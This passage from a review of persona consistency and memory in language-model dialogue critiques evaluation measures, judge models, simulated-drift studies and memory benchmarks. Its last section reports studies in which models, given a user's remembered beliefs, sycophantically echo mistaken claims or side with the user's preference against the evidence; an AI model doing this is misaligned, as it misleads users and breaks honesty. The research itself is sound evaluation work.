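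Using the score during training creates a further problem. Li and colleagues used it to decide when to stop training. In *PersoDPO*, Afzoon, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) used it, together with other automatic metrics, both to choose the preferred and rejected replies and to evaluate the trained model. A higher score may therefore partly reflect the model's fit to the classifier rather than better consistency. Their results are also hard to compare with those in other papers, since they state that they rescaled all scores to between 0 and 1 but report negative C.scores.

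### Scoring whole conversations

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) replaced the NLI classifier with a judge model, Llama 3.1 70B. It studied language models that simulate a chat partner, a student and a therapy patient. Its three measures use a function J(*x*, *y*), which is 1 if the judge finds *x* and *y* consistent and 0 otherwise. P is the persona, and *r*ₜ is the *t*-th of the simulated person's T lines.

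**Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of lines that agree with the persona:

(1/T) × Σₜ J(P, *r*ₜ)

**Line-to-line consistency** is the share of lines, from the second onwards, that agree with everything the simulated person has said before:

(1/(T − 1)) × Σₜ₌₂ minᵢ₍ᵢ<ₜ₎ J(*r*ᵢ, *r*ₜ)

Because the score is a minimum, a line scores 0 if it conflicts with any earlier line. In practice the judge receives the conversation so far, but not the persona, and lists the earlier lines that clearly conflict with the new one.

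**Question-and-answer (Q&A) consistency** tests whether the model still gives the right answers to K questions about its persona as the conversation goes on:

(1/(TK)) × Σₜ Σₖ J(*a*ₖ, *â*ₜₖ)

Here *a*ₖ is the correct answer to question *k*, and *â*ₜₖ is the model's answer after line *t*. The judge writes five multiple-choice questions from the persona, each with five options, and later marks the answers. But the model can see its persona and the conversation when it answers, so it can look up the right answer even if it has been contradicting that fact for the last twenty lines. The assistant that could recall a nut allergy but recommended almond flour would do well on this test.

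One of their sample conversations shows how the measures can miss a sustained invention. The persona describes Ethan Thompson, who grew up in Chippewa Falls, Wisconsin, and is a sustainability coordinator at a brewery. He once interned at a non-profit that protects local waterways. In conversation, the model playing him makes up a different life:

| Ethan's line | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|
| He is from the Pacific Northwest, became a wilderness first responder and works for a search-and-rescue non-profit | Inconsistent |
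| He once went down a cliff alone to rescue a hiker with a broken leg | Inconsistent |
| He joined the non-profit through a mentor and has worked with it for over five years | Consistent |
| The non-profit has found creative ways to reach underserved communities | Consistent |
| Its programmes have built community and pride | Consistent |

Three of the five lines pass, so prompt-to-line consistency is 3/5 = 0.6. The judge compares each line with the persona without the rest of the conversation, so "the non-profit" in the third line could be any environmental group, and the judge's explanation is that the line fits Ethan's interest in conservation. A reader who has followed the conversation knows that it is the invented employer. Since the last two lines continue the same story, a judge with the full conversation might reasonably fail all five and give a score of 0.

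The judge also rejects the first two lines for different reasons. Coming from the Pacific Northwest contradicts the persona. The judge rejects the cliff rescue because the persona mentions no background in search and rescue or climbing. The rescue itself doesn't contradict anything, so the measure has counted a hallucination as a contradiction. The mentor in the third line is equally unsupported, but the judge accepts that line.

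The other two measures would probably miss the invented career. Ethan's lines mostly fit together, so line-to-line consistency would be high, and if the model were asked where he grew up, it could find the answer, Chippewa Falls, in its persona. Abdulhai and colleagues noticed the weakness of the line-to-line measure. In two of their three models, it rose in longer conversations while prompt-to-line consistency fell, even though each new line had more earlier lines to conflict with. Their explanation is that lines that depart from the persona tend to agree with one another.

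The sample conversations also contain clear scoring errors. The judge is instructed to answer YES if a line contradicts the persona. One simulated student, who is meant to connect ideas across subjects, links Homer to Greek tragedy and philosophy. For three of the five lines, the judge explains that this fits the persona but still answers YES, so a student who followed the persona scores 0.4. Another student is meant to propose practical case studies but makes only general remarks about Napoleon. The judge's explanations describe three of the five lines as contradicting the persona, but none includes the word YES, so the conversation scores a perfect 1.0. Abdulhai and colleagues scored about 39,000 lines, and a few examples can't show how often this happened, but they suggest that the program recording the scores checked only for the word YES and ignored the explanation.

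### Judges and people

Abdulhai and colleagues checked their judge by having thirty people rate lines from 1 to 6, counting ratings of 4 or more as consistent. Unlike the judge in the prompt-to-line measure, these raters saw the conversation so far. The first three columns of figures show the judge's agreement with the raters on each measure, and the last shows the raters' agreement with one another.

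| Task | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Q&A | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended conversation | 74.6% | 94.3% | 49.6% | 71.3% |
| Education | 90.0% | 89.8% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Mental health | 88.2% | 89.8% | 78.2% | 74.9% |

In open-ended conversation, the judge agreed with people on Q&A consistency only about half the time. The paper separately lists agreement between people on Q&A consistency at 74.6%.

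High percentage agreement can also be misleading when nearly every line is consistent. In open-ended conversation, the judge gave the three models line-to-line scores of 0.90 or more, so a judge that marked every line as consistent might have agreed with people almost as often. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

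The paper's average kappas differ between the text and the tables. The text gives 0.400 between the judge and people and 0.063 among people, while the tables give 0.552 and 0.303. The text's averages cannot come from the tables, where every judge–human kappa is at least 0.444 and every human–human kappa is at least 0.213. They may be left over from an earlier version of the analysis. One table entry also looks wrong. Q&A consistency in open-ended conversation has a kappa of 0.504 and a raw agreement of 49.6%, but kappa can't be higher than the raw agreement it is based on. Either the two numbers describe different sets of ratings or one of them is a mistake.

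On either set of averages, the judge agrees with people more than people agree with each other, and Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that it is more reliable than human raters. This doesn't follow if they compared the judge with a consensus of several people, as their description suggests. A consensus smooths out individual quirks, so a careful human rater would also agree with it more often than with another individual. The low agreement among people suggests that whether dialogue is consistent with a persona is often a matter of opinion, especially when the persona describes moods and learning styles instead of facts like how many brothers someone has.

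Other studies find that agreement varies widely by task. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) compared a judge with one human annotator on 50 items for each task. Kappa was 0.96 for detecting refusals, 0.44 for the quality of answers to questions about a character's knowledge and experiences, and 0.12 for general instructions, where the two replies being compared were often both right or both wrong.

Judges also do worse on cases that divide people. For *CPO* (2025), five annotators chose the better conversation in each of 200 role-play pairs. Where all five agreed, the best judge, DeepSeek-R1, made the same choice 73.9% of the time, and every judge became less accurate as the annotators agreed less. *CPO* describes its judges as generally consistent with people, but 73.9% was the best result on the clearest cases, where guessing would be right about half the time.

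Takayama and colleagues report a similar figure for GPT-4o, which matched human annotators 78% of the time on 109 pairs of Japanese replies from 13-billion-parameter models. That figure excludes draws. People declared a draw in 14% of pairs and GPT-4o in only 3%, so GPT-4o picked a winner in some pairs where people saw no difference. It also graded persona consistency and naturalness together, so the 78% does not measure how well it spots contradictions.

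*PersonaEval* (2025) tests a more basic skill, whether a judge model can tell from a dialogue which character is speaking. It concludes that judge models are not yet "human enough" to evaluate role-play. Performance depended on a model's general reasoning ability rather than on specialised role-play training.

That would favour newer judges, and some evidence suggests that they do better. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), a study of memory in role-playing systems, GPT-5.1's scores on 200 queries correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators. The annotators' scores correlated at 0.88 with each other, so there was little room for improvement. Gemini 3 Pro gave nearly the same average scores as GPT-5.1. However, two judges could make the same mistakes, and a high correlation only means that scores rise and fall together. A judge whose scores correlate highly with the annotators'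 could still pass Ethan's mentor, particularly if it received his lines one at a time.

### Separating invention from contradiction

None of these automatic measures reports hallucination separately. The table below shows how each would treat a contradiction of the nurse's persona ("I'm an only child") and an unsupported addition to it ("My older brother is a pilot").

| Measure | "I'm an only child" | "My older brother is a pilot" |
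|---|---|---|
| Dialogue NLI test | Contradicting, if it is among the candidates | No category for it |
| C.score | −1 | Usually 0, or +1 if the classifier credits the mention of a brother |
| Prompt-to-line | Inconsistent | Either verdict, depending on how the judge treats missing facts |
| Line-to-line | Passes unless an earlier line mentioned siblings | Passes unless an earlier line conflicts with it |
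| Q&A | Missed if the model still answers from its persona | Missed, because no question covers it |

Prompt-to-line consistency comes closest to measuring hallucination, since the judge sometimes flags unsupported claims, as it did with the cliff rescue. But the judge records these as contradictions, so the score doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error. Line-to-line consistency instead catches later replies that contradict an invented detail.

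Human ratings don't automatically separate contradiction from hallucination either. Welleck and colleagues asked people to mark which of a model's replies were consistent with its persona and which contradicted it. Before re-ranking, the raters marked about a quarter of the replies as consistent and about a quarter as contradictory. The unmarked half or so could include questions, small talk and invented details, such as relatives the persona doesn't mention.

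A measure could use NLI's existing labels to distinguish contradictions from hallucinations. It would first split each reply into separate claims about the character, leaving out questions and pleasantries, and then compare each claim with the persona and everything said so far. Conflicting claims would count as contradictions, and merely unsupported ones as hallucinations. Splitting the reply would keep the persona's support for one claim, such as the dog named Pedro, from masking an unsupported claim beside it. Dziri and colleagues' linguists made a similar judgment by hand when they labelled replies that went beyond a source text. This judgment would be easier to automate in benchmarks of user memory, because their designers know every fact that the simulated user has given.

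Until persona studies do something similar, a better C.score or prompt-to-line score is at most evidence of fewer contradictions. A model could improve on either score while inventing as much as before, and it could raise its C.score just by repeating a persona fact, such as having a dog, more often.

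## What simulated long conversations show

PersonaChat's conversations end before either speaker has much chance to drift from their persona, and few people will chat with a test model for an hour. Researchers therefore simulate long conversations. They give one model a persona and have it talk to a second model, or answer a list of prepared questions, for dozens of turns. Because they choose both the persona and the length, they can judge early and late replies by the same standard. But each conversation takes place in one sitting, so these studies can't show how a system behaves when a user comes back after three weeks. Simulated partners also may not get bored, change the subject or object to mistakes as real users would.

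### Three small models in three roles

Abdulhai and colleagues tested three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each model played three roles: a student with one of 27 learning styles, a therapy patient with one of 100 conditions, and a stranger with a life story in an open-ended chat. Another model played the teacher, therapist or chat partner. The conversations ran to 10, 20, 40 or 60 lines, counting both speakers. They total about 39,000 lines, which is consistent with 1,200 conversations spread evenly over the four lengths.

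Even before corrective training, the prompts included reminders to stay in role and keep replies short, and the software generated a new reply whenever a model stopped playing its role. The scores below are averages from before that training, and a score of 1 means that the judge model found no inconsistency.

| Role | Model | Against the persona | Against its own earlier lines | Questions about the persona |
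|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.824 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| Student | Gemma 2 2B | 0.511 | 0.928 | 0.870 |
| Student | Mistral 7B | 0.728 | 0.975 | 0.892 |
| Patient | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.657 | 0.681 | 0.779 |
| Patient | Gemma 2 2B | 0.665 | 0.984 | 0.854 |
| Patient | Mistral 7B | 0.863 | 0.964 | 0.810 |
| Open conversation | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.619 | 0.992 | 0.752 |
| Open conversation | Gemma 2 2B | 0.871 | 0.900 | 0.780 |
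| Open conversation | Mistral 7B | 0.955 | 0.984 | 0.793 |

No model was the most consistent in every role. Llama followed its persona best as a student and worst in open conversation, while Gemma did the reverse. Abdulhai and colleagues note that Llama's conversation was much more varied than Mistral's. Some of Mistral's lead may come from blander replies, since a model that makes few specific claims has few chances to contradict its persona.

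They also ran 30 conversations with two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B. Both followed their personas almost perfectly in open conversation (0.974 and 0.989) and did well as students (0.946 and 0.973). As patients they scored only 0.639 and 0.459, below all three small models. Larger size seems to have helped the models stay consistent with a life story, but not with depression or anxiety. Llama 3.1 70B was also the judge, so it graded its own replies.

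### Consistent with an invented past

In open conversation, the judge found that about 38% of Llama 3.1 8B's lines conflicted with the persona, but fewer than 1% conflicted with the model's own earlier lines. Llama seems to have invented a background and then kept to it, much as the model playing Ethan kept up his search-and-rescue career. If it had made up a new answer each time, it would have contradicted itself often. When it played a patient, about a third of its lines conflicted with its earlier ones, so this pattern depends on the role.

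A likely reason is that each reply becomes part of the input for the next. After a few exchanges, the context contains the persona once and the invented past several times, in the character's own voice. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) offers some support for this. Between turns 6 and 24, its role-playing models relied less on the dialogue context and more on their own output. The shift was larger for well-known characters than for characters absent from the training data.

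A similar failure occurs in tasks without personas. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave 15 models the same instructions either all at once or spread over several turns. Performance on six tasks was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces, and models that went wrong did not recover. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models keep their abilities but misread what the user wants. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report that even frontier models still have the problem. These studies don't test memory for a character's facts, but they make it more plausible that a fact invented early in a conversation would persist.

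A speaker can also agree with earlier lines simply by repeating them. In another of Abdulhai and colleagues' sample conversations, the persona is Deborah, a community liaison who has lived in West Virginia all her life. Her partner, Emilia, talks about the scenery around Duluth. By the third exchange, both speakers are repeating the same sentence about "the vibrant beauty of the Duluth area's parks and trails", and both claim Emilia's home and Deborah's job. The line-to-line measure detects little of this because a repeated sentence doesn't contradict itself.

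Deborah's case also shows a weakness of using two models to simulate a conversation. *Persistent Personas?* points out that such experiments do not separate the effect of a long conversation from the effect of talking to another model. Deborah lost track of her home town within three exchanges, so length can hardly be the cause.

### Scores by conversation length

Abdulhai and colleagues' appendix breaks down Llama 3.1 8B's agreement with its persona by conversation length:

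| Length of conversation | Student | Patient | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lines | 0.848 | 0.738 | 0.488 |
| 20 lines | 0.798 | 0.680 | 0.609 |
| 40 lines | 0.823 | 0.638 | 0.665 |
| 60 lines | 0.829 | 0.571 | 0.714 |

These are averages over whole conversations, so they understate how much the later lines differ from the earlier ones. If longer conversations begin like shorter ones, simple arithmetic recovers the difference. For the patient, an average of 0.738 over 10 lines and 0.680 over 20 implies that lines 11 to 20 averaged 2 × 0.680 − 0.738 = 0.622. The same calculation for the other stretches gives:

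| Part of the conversation | Student | Patient | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines 1–10 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Lines 11–20 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Lines 21–40 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Lines 41–60 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

Consistency shows no clear trend for the student, falls steeply for the patient, and improves for the stranger in open conversation. If each average covers about 100 conversations, as the total number of lines suggests, the changes for the patient and the stranger are too large to be chance. Averaging the three roles hides these changes almost completely, since the combined score is 0.69 at 10 lines and 0.70 at 60. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a gradual decline for Llama, presumably based on their runs of 200 and 300 lines.

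Scores in open conversation probably improved because the topics changed, not because the model returned to its persona. Strangers start by asking where the other person is from and what they do, and an invented answer to either question plainly contradicts the life story. Later they move on to general themes, where a judge that reads each line separately finds fewer contradictions. The judge's verdicts on Ethan followed this pattern. The score would therefore rise even if a model invented a past at the start and never corrected it.

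The patient's decline is also hard to interpret, partly because the judge can be very strict. One persona, Alex, is an IT technician with severe imposter syndrome who attributes his successes to luck. In the sample conversation, he feels that he is "on borrowed time" and that one wrong move will bring everything crashing down. The judge marks this as inconsistent because it expresses fear of failure and doesn't mention luck, though many readers would call it a textbook description of imposter syndrome. The conversation scores 0.4, although all five of Alex's lines arguably fit the persona.

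Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may also penalise justified changes in a persona. Henry, a construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes, brushes off four questions from the therapist, then admits that he is afraid of being exposed as less put together than he pretends. The judge marks this last line as inconsistent. But the therapist was prompted to push gently past surface-level responses, so Henry's admission could equally be a sign that the therapy is working.

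Some of the decline may still be a real fault. The patient role was created because simulated patients tend to recover from depression within a few turns, which no therapist would expect. Human raters also agreed with most of the judge's verdicts on patients. A study could separate implausible cures from reasonable progress only if its personas specified how the patient may change, and these personas do not.

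### Steady decline or levelling off

*Persistent Personas?* removes the second model's influence by preparing the user's side in advance. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including Gaston and HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Six were open models with 4 to 49 billion parameters, and the seventh was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The user's side was either an interview about the character's life or a series of ordinary requests from real users, about things like a shortbread recipe or a four-day trip to Lyon. At ten points in each dialogue, the researchers added test questions to the conversation so far and scored the answers.

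The characters' knowledge, style and ability to stay in role all declined, and did so faster when the user was asking for practical help. Larger models declined less, but even the largest declined significantly. Every dialogue fitted easily within the amount of text the models could process, so exceeding that limit did not cause the decline.

The replies also became more like those of the same model without a persona. By the final round, the number of word patterns that distinguished the two sets of replies had fallen by 41%. For example, after 102 rounds of interview, Gemma 3 27B was playing the vampire Lestat when it answered a question about crack cocaine with "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant".

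According to the study, its dialogues were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. The prepared questions were shuffled and did not depend on the model's earlier answers. Because the characters are famous, a model could answer some questions from its training without using the stored description, so the decline might have been different for an unknown character, such as a nurse with two brothers.

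In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift levels off. They measure drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the test model and GPT-4.1, which compares the probabilities the two models give to each possible next token and is zero if those probabilities are identical. In one experiment, Llama and Qwen models had to rewrite a passage as three formal bullet points while the user made conflicting requests, such as adding a personal anecdote. In another, the models played airline and retail customers. Divergence rose and fell from turn to turn but did not keep growing.

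To estimate where it settles, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change from each turn to the next:

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b × D_t + noise

The expected change is zero when D equals −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B in the rewriting task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the plateau was 20.4. The paper interprets a negative b as a restoring force that pulls the model back when it strays too far.

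But a negative b would appear even without such a force. If D varies at random around a fixed average, with each turn independent of the last, a high value will usually be followed by a lower one because most values are lower, and the expected slope is −1. The three fitted slopes were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. Slow drift could also go unnoticed. If D rose by 1 unit per turn over eight turns, with random variation of about 4 units (close to what remained unexplained for Llama 3.1 70B), the expected slope would still be about −0.8. The rewriting task lasted only eight turns, so it can rule out runaway growth over that span but not a gradual decline over a hundred.

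The two findings are compatible. If a persona fades into the model's default behaviour, the decline must stop once only the default remains. A plateau is therefore reassuring only if the model's behaviour is still close to the persona, and Dongre and colleagues' results leave this unclear. In one of their tables, a judge model gives the simulated customers an average of 2.7 to 2.9 out of 5, but in another, largely the same models score 4.1 to 4.4.

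*The Assistant Axis* and *ContextEcho* found that drift also depends on the topic and the model. A single curve is therefore unlikely to fit all conversations.

### Answering in character and acting in character

Studies of newer models suggest that whether researchers find drift also depends on whether they ask the model about its persona or observe its behaviour. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller open-weight models played a student with moderate or severe ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns in the 28-turn conversation, four judge models rated 18 symptoms without seeing the persona. The study excluded mild cases because earlier work had found almost no drift in them. That work also found that models still describe themselves correctly when asked directly, even as the symptoms fade from their ordinary conversation.

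The experiment compared several ways to remind the model of its persona, across 1,200 conversations. Repeating the full persona reduced drift by 35–38%, although the text was already in the model's context. A two-sentence reminder to follow the persona reduced it by 22–27%. The best method reduced it by 87% by having a second model write instructions about which symptoms to show more or less. The second model received the judges' ratings for each symptom, and the same judges measured the result, so part of this improvement may come from fitting the instructions to those judges' ratings.

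In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used fiction to separate the persona's influence from the model's own tendencies. They stopped 40 stories and scripts partway through and had six models play the characters from there. At five points in each replay, they interviewed a copy of each character about its knowledge, relationships and traits. Average scores ranged from 87 to 96 out of 100, and the median change over the story was zero for every model, so there was no drift by this measure.

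They then examined 3,846 consequential choices by characters. They removed each character's persona, keeping only the name, location and factual memories, and let the model choose again. In about three quarters of cases, the persona allowed the choice the model made without it. In about one in six, the model held back where the persona called for pressing on. The persona demonstrably changed the strength of the character's action in fewer than one case in five. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. Characters with high interview scores were no more likely to act on their personas.

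The interview results are encouraging for a persona made of plain facts, because a question about siblings is much like an interview question. The interviews are less useful for predicting behaviour.

### Positive and negative personas

If models tend to return to a cheerful, helpful default, they should play gloomy characters less well. *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) tested this with sentences from ConvAI2, a version of PersonaChat. A sentiment classifier labelled 2,691 of them as positive, 1,006 as negative and 2,429 as neutral or weak. The researchers combined these into 10,000 profiles of each type (positive, negative and mixed), using an NLI model to keep out sentences that contradicted each other. A model then wrote a whole dialogue for each profile.

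Negative profiles led to clearly more contradictions than positive ones in four open models and in GPT-4o. But only GPT-4o contradicted negative profiles clearly more often than ordinary ones. In the open models, the gap seems to arise mainly because positive profiles are easier to stay consistent with than ordinary ones.

The negative profiles are also extreme, since real personas usually mix positive and negative sentences. If sentences were combined at random, about one five-line persona in 8,000 would be entirely negative and one in 60 entirely positive.

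The models wrote both speakers' lines in a single pass, for dialogues of roughly 10 to 16 turns. The results therefore show that some personas are harder to follow than others, but not that models drift from negative ones faster. They might, since Llama's agreement with its persona fell with dialogue length only when it simulated a patient. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and harmless pushes them towards overly cheerful characters. A direct test would give the same model cheerful and gloomy versions of one persona and compare how well it keeps to each over 60 lines.

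## What tests of user memory show, in benchmarks and in a deployed product

Most tests of user memory use simulated users, so researchers can check each step against facts they invented. Records donated by real users show what a product does in practice, but they don't include a list of what the product should have remembered.

### Where the first errors enter

Chen and colleagues designed HaluMem to score the steps of a memory system separately. They used language models to create 20 fictional users whose jobs, health and tastes change over 10 to 20 years, and to write about 1,500 turns of conversation between each user and an assistant. They marked 14,948 pieces of information in these conversations, including 3,122 updates to something the user said earlier and 2,648 false details that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms. Annotators checked about half of the conversations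 and judged 95.7% of the rated items correct.

Each memory system processes the conversations in order, and GPT-4o compares the system's new entries with the marked list. When a question comes up, the system retrieves about 20 entries and GPT-4o writes the answer from them. Since the same model writes all the answers, differences between the systems should come mainly from their memories.

| System | Facts stored | Updates correct | Updates missed | Answers correct | Answers wrong | Questions unanswered |
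|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% | 15.2% | 17.6% |
| Zep | not measured | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% | 21.9% | 22.6% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% | 22.2% | 23.7% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% | 19.2% | 27.8% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% | 30.0% | 34.7% |

MemOS did best in every column. Several of the researchers also helped develop it, so an independent comparison would be welcome. The wrong answers that HaluMem calls hallucinations include contradictions of stored facts as well as inventions.

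The largest losses come at the start, when systems extract facts to store. Except for MemOS, the systems whose entries could be checked stored fewer than half of the facts. Most failed updates were never made, which Chen and colleagues trace to extraction, since a system that never stored the user's old job title has nothing to replace when the user is promoted. At most about 1% of updates were made incorrectly, but they warn that this low rate is not reassuring, because so few updates got far enough to go wrong.

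A longer version of the test supports their account. It has the same facts and questions, but adds unrelated exchanges about history, science and mathematics until each user's record reaches about a million tokens. The share of facts that Mem0 stored fell from 43% to 3%, the share of updates it made correctly from 25.5% to 1.5%, and the share of questions it answered correctly from 53% to 28%. Even the 28% overstates how well it remembered, because the right response to 828 of the 3,467 questions (24%) is that the user never mentioned the matter. A system that stored nothing and always answered "I don't know" would therefore score about 24%.

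Something after extraction must be failing too. Supermemory stored about as many facts as Mem0 in the shorter test but got a third fewer updates right. In the longer test it stored more facts, 53%, but its correct updates rose only from 16.4% to 17.0%. The problem could be retrieval, because the test looks for each update among only the ten entries most similar to it, so a stored update ranked eleventh counts as missed.

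Systems that store more also store more falsehoods. MemOS saved 71,793 entries, nearly five times the number of marked items, and accepted 55% of the assistant's false details (71% in the longer test). Memobase accepted only 19%, but it also missed most of the true facts. In one of the paper's examples, the assistant says that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user's reply names Linda and Joseph, but the system still stores Mark. A hallucination in one reply can thus be stored as a fact, and later replies can repeat it while staying faithful to the stored memory.

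### Deciding which of two facts holds

HaluMem mostly treats the newer of two conflicting statements as correct. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also tests cases where that rule fails. It has 12 simulated users, each with about 50 conversations in which two statements about the same thing disagree. In some cases, the user's situation has changed, for example after a move. In others, the later statement is false, such as a second birthplace, or both statements are true in different circumstances, such as a user liking coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. The benchmark also includes similar facts about the user's friends and family that could be mistaken for the right entry.

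| System | Real change | False contradiction | Depends on circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 50% | 19% | 16% |
| Memobase | 41% | 42% | 24% |
| Letta | 40% | 22% | 84% |
| MemOS | 38% | 44% | 84% |
| A-Mem | 36% | 26% | 71% |
| Mem0 | 12% | 19% | 77% |

A system that always kept the newest statement would handle every real change and fail on every false contradiction. LangMem's scores tend toward this pattern. To do well on both, a system has to know that people can change jobs and cities but not birthplaces. MemOS, which some of these researchers also helped develop, had the best average. Its lead over Memobase on false contradictions is weak evidence that it handles them better, because there are only about 200 such questions.

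The scoring of false contradictions is debatable. If a user gives one birthplace in March and another in November, the benchmark treats the first as true, but the user could equally have been correcting a mistake. A sensible assistant would ask which is right, but it would first have to notice the conflict, and even the best system recognised only 25% of them. The high scores in the last column also need careful interpretation, because those questions name the preference and ask when it applies. A system could answer them correctly and still fail to apply the preference when making suggestions, for example by recommending coffee at bedtime.

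Tao and colleagues also checked whether the right entry was among the first three that each system retrieved. On real changes, LangMem retrieved it for 78% of questions but answered only 50% correctly, so for at least 28% of questions it had the current fact and still answered wrongly. The true share could be higher, because LangMem may have answered some questions correctly without the right entry. For most of the other systems and conflicts, failing to retrieve the right entry was the bigger problem.

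### Keeping or replacing old entries

Mem0 may have scored 12% on real changes because its newer version only adds memories during normal use, which *StaleBench* (2026) found by comparing two versions of the software. Given 329 statements, the newer version created 857 entries and updated none. Under the same conditions, the older version made 149 updates and 31 deletions and finished with 238 entries. When given a fact and its replacement, the older version kept only the replacement, while the newer one kept both and ranked the outdated fact first. *MoM* (2026) similarly reports that Mem0 recorded the change in only 8.6% of cases where a new fact overrode an old one. A benchmark score for a memory product therefore applies to the version tested, and a later version can be worse at what the test measured.

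Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested how much harm outdated memory entries can do. They compared an append-only memory, which keeps every entry active, with no memory and with their own method, which withdraws an entry when newer evidence contradicts it. Their main experiment tests memory about tools rather than people. A simulated agent learns which tool works for a type of file, and then the rules change. In the 40 tasks after the change, the agent succeeded 21.0% of the time with append-only memory, 30.9% with no memory and 95.0% with their method.

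Their explanation takes one line of algebra. Let ξ be the probability that the memory supplies an outdated entry, η the probability that the agent then follows it, and *b* the gain in accuracy from entries that are still correct. Memory is worse than none if:

ξη > *b*

If the old entry appears in 60% of cases and the agent follows it in half of those, it causes errors in 30% of all cases. The rest of the memory would have to raise accuracy by more than 30 percentage points to make up for that.

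The tool experiment sets η unrealistically high because a fixed program picks the action, with no language model that could take into account which entry is newer. The same is true of the experiment on changed user preferences, where the user's latest feedback determines the right answer and old entries are therefore of little use. After the change, append-only memory scored 13.8%, no memory 83.7%, and the best version of the paper's method 87.2%. Over the whole experiment, that version was indistinguishable from no memory.

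A third experiment is closer to a real assistant, because a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answers questions from a list of facts in which later ones overrule earlier ones. Append-only memory scored 58.3%, while overwriting the old value and the method from *TEPA* each scored 89.0%. Keeping outdated facts lowered the score, but Zhou and colleagues give no score without memory, so only the experiments with fixed programs support the claim that memory can be worse than none.

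Replacing entries is also risky, because the system has to recognise that "we've finally settled in Porto" concerns the same fact as "lives in Madrid". When Zhou and colleagues made this matching fail 20% of the time in the tool experiment, success fell from 95.0% to 77.7%. With a much longer version of the fact list, their method got nothing right, while append-only memory got 35% right.

Other studies disagree about whether old entries should be removed. *DynamicMem* (2026) found that HippoRAG2, which in effect only adds entries, correctly answered 68% of questions about changed preferences, against 56–59% for the other memory systems. *MoM* tested the same system on long streams of replaced facts and got outdated answers 22–36% of the time, compared with 4–7% for a method that ranks old entries lower without deleting them. The results may differ because *DynamicMem* includes preferences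 that the user refines rather than replaces. If someone who liked jazz now mainly wants jazz piano, the old entry is still true, whereas a move to Porto makes the old entry about where they live false.

Overwriting memories too readily also hurts performance. *AtomMem* (2026) compared two update rules on the same set of extracted facts. The first rewrote an entry whenever new information concerned the same item, and made 959 rewrites. The second changed an entry only when new information logically conflicted with it. It made 301 changes and did better on every measure. Most of the extra rewrites presumably replaced information that was still true.

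### Correct memories, wrong answers

A memory entry can be accurate, current and retrieved, and still lead to a bad reply. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a user's remembered beliefs make a model depart from the facts. In its opening example, the user once mentioned learning at school that the Great Wall can be seen from space. The memory of that remark is correct, but the model goes wrong if it treats the remark as evidence when the user later asks a neutral question about the wall.

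The table gives results for factual questions of this kind. The sycophancy rate is the share of answers that match the user's mistaken belief.

| Model's information | Qwen3-8B: correct | Qwen3-8B: sycophancy rate | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: correct | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 49.1% | 27.4% | 74.3% | 18.7% |
| Full past conversation | 30.6% | 44.7% | 61.7% | 32.7% |
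| Entries from a memory system (range of seven) | 26.0–36.0% | 44.5–64.7% | 56.3–63.4% | 32.0–42.7% |

The model had no access to the user's belief in the first row, so those rates can't reflect sycophancy and instead show how often it makes the mistake on its own. Memory raised the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 13 to 24 points, roughly doubling it. Providing the full conversation raised it almost as much as the memory systems did, so the effect does not depend on a particular way of storing or retrieving the belief.

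Another task asks for a decision where the evidence goes against the user's preference, such as a comparison of laptops where the user's favourite has weaker specifications. Given the full conversation, Qwen3-8B sided with the preference 99% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 40%. When Supermemory supplied the entries, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate was 98%. Much of that may not be sycophancy, because the evidence also had to be retrieved from the earlier conversation, and a model that receives only the user's opinion of the laptop has little else to base a decision on. In the corresponding runs with Qwen3-8B, the necessary information was missing in nearly all of Supermemory's errors.

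Xiang and colleagues tried two simple remedies on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The first, an instruction to use memory only where appropriate, improved decisions against a preference by 32 points with the full conversation and by 10 with A-Mem. But it lowered scores by 13 to 21 points on requests where the preference should have counted, such as recommendations. It raised the average score across all tasks by 5 points with the full conversation but lowered it slightly with each of the three memory systems they tested. The second remedy, asking "Are you sure?", lowered average scores by 10 to 28 points.

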